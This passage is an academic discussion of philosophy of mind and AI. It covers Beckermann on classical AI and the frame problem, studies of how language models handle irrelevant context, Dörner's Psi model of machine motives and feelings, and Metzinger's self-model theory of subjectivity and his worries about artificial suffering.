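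Beckermann still considers the classical AI programs models in another sense, and returns to Descartes to explain it. Descartes thought that the stomach grinds up food and that the finest particles then pass through tiny holes in the gut, as if through a sieve. Almost all the details of his physiology were wrong, because explaining digestion takes chemistry, which he did not have. But he convinced other scientists that they could explain life in natural terms, and in the end they largely did. Beckermann suggests that the classical AI programs could play the same part for the mind that clocks and pipe organs played for the body. Though not realistic or adequate models, they take away the mind's "aura of the inexplicable" by indicating how an explanation could work in principle.

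The comparison is more convincing as history than as proof. Chemists' later success showed that Descartes's clocks pointed in a useful direction. But a wrong model can also lead researchers nowhere, and in 1994 nobody could tell which kind of model the AI programs were. Beckermann was careful to hedge with "could" and "perhaps". However, the computer does refute one of Descartes's arguments outright. He thought that a mechanism needs a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action, and any programmable machine is a counterexample.

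The negative half of the verdict depends on a condition that no longer holds for AI as a whole, since AI has moved on to trained networks. It still applies to the classical programs, and to anyone who thinks, like Fodor, that the mind works as they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor himself held that anything people know could turn out to be relevant when they form beliefs, and he saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining belief formation computationally. Some philosophers have argued that networks face the frame problem too.

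### Relevance in language models

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2026) begin with the same part of the *Discourse* as Beckermann and observe that large language models appear to challenge what Descartes claimed about machines and speech. They also explain how these models handle context. A model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers. At every layer of the network, a mechanism called attention updates each list with information from the others, weighted by their relevance in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the model connect "it" with "class". During training, the model learns how to set these weights.

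This suggests a way out of Beckermann's paradox. He assumed that a system can tell whether an inference is relevant only by drawing it or by already knowing its result. A trained network estimates what matters from patterns in earlier examples and does not need a list of things to ignore, though its estimate can be wrong.

How often it is wrong depends a lot on the test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Shoko Oka (2025) gave 13 models a list of ten facts about a city, including a broken-down car, mimosas in bloom and an apartment building about to collapse. The models had to say which facts affect the route to the library. Then a path was closed and the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum, so train delays became relevant. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, while several small models scored close to zero. But Oka used only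 one scenario, and the grader was ChatGPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested. More importantly, the models had only ten facts to consider, whereas R1D1's difficulty was that nobody had drawn up a short list for it.

Models do worse in tests with more irrelevant material. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues added random documents, unrelated chat histories and misleading passages to tasks from 11 datasets, and the performance of leading models fell by up to 80%. The models focused disproportionately on the distractors. Letting them compute for longer made the results worse, whereas R2D1 failed because it ran out of time. Rewarding models during training for identifying the useful information helped considerably.

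Irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reason more briefly about hard mathematics and science problems when the problems follow a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays than when they appear alone. Average scores may hide such effects. According to *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), adding irrelevant context flips individual answers even where overall accuracy looks stable.

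AI agents, which act on their plans, can make a mistake similar to R1's. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent planned moves in the board game Diplomacy by trying them out inside a language model, and the researchers then replayed its orders in the real game engine. When the model wasn't given the other players' moves, it predicted more success than the plans achieved in the engine. When the agent compared more candidate moves, the predicted advantage grew but the real one did not. The comparison with R1 is imperfect because part of the agent's trouble was uncertainty about its opponents, whereas the bomb had no plans of its own. But the models also misjudged the effects of actions that nobody had taken, and did so much less after further training if they were given the other players' moves.

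Other researchers try to limit the damage from effects that an agent fails to foresee. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists several approaches. One is to penalise an agent for making states of the world unreachable. Another is to replace its real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that dangerous actions can be detected without doing harm. The first approach might have taught R1 to be careful with bombs if its training had included them.

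Opinions differ on what this means for the frame problem. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) still treats it as unexplained and defines it as an AI's inability to tell important factors from unimportant ones by itself. Such a general claim is no longer true, since even Oka's small test shows that some models can do this in simple cases. *Realize What Matters* (2026) takes a more practical approach, turning a psychological theory by John Vervaeke and colleagues into principles for organising large amounts of information for a model. According to the theory, what is relevant depends on the task and emerges as a person interacts with the environment.

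Beckermann's remark that no simple solution was in sight is therefore out of date in one respect. Machines can now find what is relevant, often well enough to be useful, by a general method whose basic idea is fairly simple. The method is not reliable, however, and it does not explain relevance, because its criteria are spread over billions of learned connection strengths that nobody can read directly.

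It is also unclear whether the success of this method supports Haugeland. The models' internal states are lists of numbers and do not look like sentences. But Millière and Buckner report that researchers have found mechanisms in such networks that bind properties to objects, much as a sentence does, and that philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to a language of thought. If it does, sentence-like representation did not cause the classical programs to fail, and the more likely cause is their reliance on handwritten axioms and step-by-step deduction.

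## Metzinger and Dörner: consciousness and feeling as natural processes

The robots in Beckermann's chapter pursued their battery because their designers had given them that goal. Two other contributors looked for natural explanations of what such machines seem to lack. Dörner asked whether feelings can be mechanised, in a chapter with the same title as his 1992 Bamberg working paper. Metzinger wrote about the experience of being a self.

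### Why the vacuum cleaner goes to the socket

In *Gibt es künstliche Intelligenz?* ("Is There Artificial Intelligence?"), Dörner (2013) points out that a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery drives to the socket without knowing why. If it knew that it went there for energy, and the socket was dead, it could look for a charged battery in the kitchen cupboard. This would be intelligent only if the machine had thought of it, not if a programmer had listed the cupboard as a fallback. The essay was written almost twenty years after the Berlin lectures and is more about intelligence than feeling, but it explains why Dörner thought an intelligent machine would need motives of its own.

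His main example is a computer game about Australian bush fires. Helicopters look for fires and report them, tracked vehicles find their way there, and no two vehicles head for the same fire. Each unit follows only ten to fifteen if-then rules, though together they look like a team.

A vehicle that cannot get through a forest may set a gap in the trees as its next goal, then another gap, and eventually arrive back at the first. An early version of the program had no rule for this. In the later version, if the vehicle sets an intermediate goal for the second time, it switches on a variable called "circle", deletes its intermediate goals and heads straight for the fire again. This often helps. Dörner denies that the vehicle has noticed it is driving in circles. The programmer could just as well have named the variable "jjtzXP", and only the programmer knows what a repeated goal indicates.

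A traveller planning a train journey from Bamberg to Lauscha can do more. She works forwards from one connection to the next, finds that she would arrive much too late, and starts again with an earlier train. If this keeps happening, she can ask why, see that she considers the arrival time only at the end, and plan backwards from it instead. Dörner calls this an insight because she understands why the new method has to be better and has not merely noticed that it works. He accordingly defines intelligence as the ability to reprogram oneself for a new task.

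Dörner also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The completeness result that Beckermann used holds only for first-order logic. In second-order logic, which also allows general statements about properties and relations, no set of rules can derive everything that follows. Dörner infers that any system of rules for acting will always miss some methods that would work. This goes too far, because nothing in the fire engines' rules seems to need second-order logic. His own example, that B is slower than A if A is faster than B, can be stated in first-order logic. His simpler reason, that programmers do not think of everything, is enough without Gödel's theorem.

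He believed that a machine could in principle reprogram itself as the traveller does. It would require language, mental images, a large store of experience, curiosity and probably a need for competence. He wrote that people enjoy thinking because understanding something new pleases them. A real artificial intelligence would therefore resemble an artificial living being more than the systems of 2013, and nobody could predict how it would develop.

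Machines have since acquired language, which Dörner considered one of the hard parts, and can often revise a plan that fails. They gained these abilities mostly without anything like a need for competence. His list may therefore describe how people become intelligent rather than what every intelligent machine must have.

### A fire engine that gets angry

Dörner developed his account of motives and feelings into a theory called Psi, which he set out at length in *Bauplan für eine Seele* ("Blueprint for a Soul", 1999). In this theory, an agent needs energy, an intact body, contact with others, certainty about what will happen, and competence, meaning the ability to bring about what it wants. Each need works like a tank that slowly drains. Successes fill the competence tank and failures drain it further.

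Several needs usually compete. The agent multiplies the strength of each need by the expected chance of success and pursues the goal with the highest result. A rival goal replaces the current one only if it scores higher by a certain margin, the selection threshold, which keeps the agent from constantly switching goals.

To use invented numbers, a fire engine built like this might have a need of 0.8 to put out a fire, a need of 0.4 for fuel, and a 0.9 chance of reaching the pump. The pull of the fuel is then 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. Each failed attempt to get through the forest lowers the engine's expectation of reaching the fire.

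| Failed attempts | Chance of reaching the fire | Pull of the fire | Goal with no threshold | Goal with a threshold of 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | fire | fire |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.48 | fire | fire |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | fuel | fire |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | fuel | fuel |

With the threshold, the engine tries once more before giving up. An observer might call it stubborn.

In the Psi theory, feelings consist largely of changes in settings like this one. Other settings are arousal, which is the agent's readiness to act, and how finely the agent perceives and plans. When failures drain the competence tank, arousal rises and planning becomes coarser. If the threshold also rises, the engine charges at the trees without looking for a better gap, which resembles anger. If the threshold stays low and the engine keeps checking its surroundings for danger, its state resembles fear.

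Such changes can be useful. R2D1, the robot that was still listing irrelevant implications when the bomb went off, had nothing to make it think less and act sooner. But the changes can also do harm. The traveller with the late trains has to think more carefully after each failure, and on Dörner's theory her frustration makes this harder. A theory that predicts the disadvantages of feelings as well as the advantages is more credible than one that treats all feelings as useful.

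The model is also a possible answer to Krämer's claim that information processing can show how people adapt to goals but not how they set values. Dörner's agent gets its goals from its needs. But it did not choose those needs and cannot reject them, so Krämer could reply that it still only adapts.

### The objection from missing experience

The angry fire engine could behave in this way and feel nothing, which is the difficulty functionalists have in explaining feeling. According to Prinz (2009), we could know the psychological functions without understanding why they require this particular quality of experience, and we could know the physiology without understanding why only some processes produce it.

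A defender of Dörner can reply that the objection assumes too much. Someone who is angry has a racing heart, thinks crudely, cannot be distracted and notices all this about herself. A machine that also monitored its own settings would have a counterpart to each of these. The critic can then point only to how anger feels as what is still missing. Dörner's model does not show whether this feeling is a further fact or only seems to be one.

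Dörner is not quite consistent about feeling. He mocks an advertisement for an "intelligent" cooker hob that heats up only when something is standing on it, and complains, among other things, that the hob is not pleased when it recognises something. This suggests that pleasure matters to him as an experience. But when he lists what a real artificial intelligence would need, he includes curiosity without saying whether the machine would have to feel it. He thinks such a machine is possible because he can describe its thinking almost as information processing. This is a good reason to expect the machine to behave as he describes, but a weaker reason to expect it to feel anything.

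### A model of oneself

Metzinger tried to answer the objection directly. The philosophers' directory PhilPeople lists his chapter, whose title means "Chimpanzees, Mirror Images, Self-Models and Subjects", on pages 41 to 70, just before Beckermann's. The fullest statement of his theory from those years is his book *Subjekt und Selbstmodell* ("Subject and Self-Model"), whose foreword is dated April 1993. The second edition (Metzinger, 1999) starts from the way people see. The visual world has a centre that seems to lie behind the eyes, as if a little man there looked out through two windows. The impression persists even though everybody knows that there is no little man. The rest of consciousness also has such a centre, and Metzinger wanted to know whether science could explain it.

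In *Die Selbstmodell-Theorie der Subjektivität* ("The Self-Model Theory of Subjectivity"), a later summary for readers outside philosophy, Metzinger breaks the problem into parts by distinguishing three features of experience. I experience my leg and my thoughts as mine. I feel that I am someone, and the same someone over time. And I am the fixed centre of my world.

Metzinger's explanation begins with the self-model, a representation whose content is the system itself. When a person wakes up, the brain activates this model and uses it to control how the person interacts with the environment. The model includes a partly innate map of the body, and parts of the model can work unconsciously. If the brain integrates the representation of a leg into the model, the person experiences the leg as her own.

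Metzinger illustrates this with an experiment by the neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran. A patient called Philip had lost his left arm but still felt it, frozen in an awkward position. Ramachandran stood a mirror upright in a cardboard box and asked Philip to put his right hand on one side and his phantom hand on the other. In the mirror, Philip saw his right hand reflected where his left should have been. When he tried to move both hands together, he cried out that he could feel his left elbow and wrist moving. The phantom arm froze again when he closed his eyes and moved once he opened them.

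There was no arm to move, so according to Metzinger it was Philip's self-model that moved, after receiving a second source of information about the left side. Philip knew he was looking at a mirror, but this did not stop the feeling. The case is good evidence that the brain constructs the experienced body.

In other cases, the sense of ownership is lost or extends too far. People with acute schizophrenia may experience thoughts that seem not to be theirs, and people with a certain kind of brain damage may disown a leg. In mania, someone may feel that their will controls everything in the world. Metzinger concludes that a leg or thought becomes "mine" through its relation to the self-model, not by its own nature. He thinks researchers could in principle measure this relation.

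Something must also distinguish a self-model from the brain's models of chairs and other people. Metzinger suggests that only the self-model constantly receives signals from inside the body, such as the sense of balance, the state of the guts and blood vessels, and the background moods that accompany the regulation of the body's chemistry. A human-like self-model thus depends on a body that has to maintain itself. The tanks of Dörner's agents would provide a simple version of these signals.

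### Looking through the model

Metzinger raises the objection that his own account leaves out experience. He writes that a critic could accuse him of fraudulent labelling, because a self-model is so far only a model of the system. An organism might have such a model, use it and keep it at the centre of its map of the world without experiencing itself as anyone.

He answers that a self arises when the system no longer recognises the model as a model. When someone looks at a book, a process in her brain represents it. The process is nothing like a book, and she is aware only of the book, not of the process. Metzinger calls such a representation transparent, because she looks straight through it. The brain activates it so quickly and reliably that the slower processes for monitoring representations don't detect the activation. There was no selection pressure to change this, because animals do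 well enough if they take what they perceive for the thing itself.

Transparency can break down. If she discovers that she is hallucinating the book, she becomes aware of it as a product of her own mind. In a lucid dream, this happens to the whole dream world at once. It does not normally happen to the self-model. A tired person at her desk finds that she is tired and sitting there, without noticing that she is experiencing a model. On Metzinger's theory, being a self consists of experiencing the self-model in this way.

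Metzinger offers the metaphor that the system confuses itself with its own picture of itself. He also warns against it, because confusion requires someone who can already mistake one thing for another, and there is nobody inside the system to do so.

The theory explains well why a creature that has experiences would have them as a self, but it is harder to explain why the creature has any experiences. The fire engine in the game also stores data about its own position and fuel, and nothing in its program identifies the data as a model. If we take the theory literally, the fire engine's self-model is already transparent, though nobody would say that it has the feeling of being someone. Metzinger rules it out by also requiring that the self-model belong to a single integrated model of the world and that the system gather events into a present moment. But a programmer could meet these conditions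 too, at least in a simple form, and Prinz's question would come up again.

Metzinger might not be too troubled by this, because he regards naturalism as a research strategy, not a creed. If some part of self-consciousness turned out to be beyond science in principle, he would count a precise explanation of why as progress.

Krämer's complaint that AI researchers leave no room for an "I" does not fit Metzinger well. In the 1993 foreword, he writes that he wants to rehabilitate the subject as a topic of serious theory after so many fashionable attempts to eliminate it. He denies that selves are among the basic constituents of the world, and Metzinger (2013) still argues that the self is not a substance that could outlast the body and brain. But he accepts that people experience being someone, and he tries to explain that experience.

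He also partly explains responsibility, arguing that self-models made it possible for people to adopt each other's perspectives, feel empathy and be conscious of guilt. Krämer could accept this as an account of how people come to feel guilty, but no model of the brain can show whether they are guilty.

### Chimpanzees in front of mirrors

The mirror test seems to show which animals have a self. The American psychologist Gordon Gallup published the original experiment in 1970. He gave four young chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but after a few days they used it to inspect parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and marked one eyebrow and the opposite ear with a red dye that they could neither feel nor smell. After they woke, he counted how often they touched the marks, first without the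 mirror and then with it. They rarely touched the marks until they had the mirror. Two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror before did not reach for their marks even when they were given one.

The control period without a mirror rules out itching as the cause. So the animals used the mirror to find a spot on their own heads. In Metzinger's terms, they must have connected the image with a model of their body. Philip's brain did something similar, but it connected the image with an arm that did not exist.

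The test with a spot on the forehead does not show that the chimpanzees experienced themselves as someone. *Entstehung des Selbstbildes* ("How the Self-Image Arises"), a chapter that describes the test, compares the chimpanzee with a television camera attached to a computer and pointed at a mirror. Such a machine might pass by moving, checking whether the thing in the mirror moves in step, and comparing the thing's appearance with a stored picture of itself. One could object that the machine experiences nothing. The same objection applies equally to the chimpanzee, but hardly anyone would raise it because the chimpanzee's brain is so similar to ours.

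Failing the mirror test proves little either, because an animal may recognise others by smell or may not care about a spot on its forehead. The test also measures something slightly different from the self in Metzinger's theory. A chimpanzee that passes treats the reflection as an image of itself, whereas Metzinger's self depends on an inner image that the animal cannot recognise as an image. An animal could have such an inner image without ever understanding mirrors.

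### Machines that might suffer

Metzinger's theory does not limit the materials from which someone could build a self, and this came to worry him. In an article on the consequences of new knowledge about the mind, Metzinger (2000) warned of military use of robotics and AI, and that research on artificial life could set off a second evolution. In 2021 he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

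His reason was the possibility of suffering, and he argued that a system can suffer if it is conscious, has a self-model, is in states that it evaluates as bad, and cannot recognise the self-model as a model. Without that recognition, the system has no distance from its bad states and has to experience them as its own. Dörner's agents already have states that count as bad for them, since their tanks run low whenever their plans fail. An agent that also had a conscious self-model it could not recognise as a model would meet all of Metzinger's conditions. Nobody could be certain that it did, because from the outside it might look exactly like the angry fire engine.
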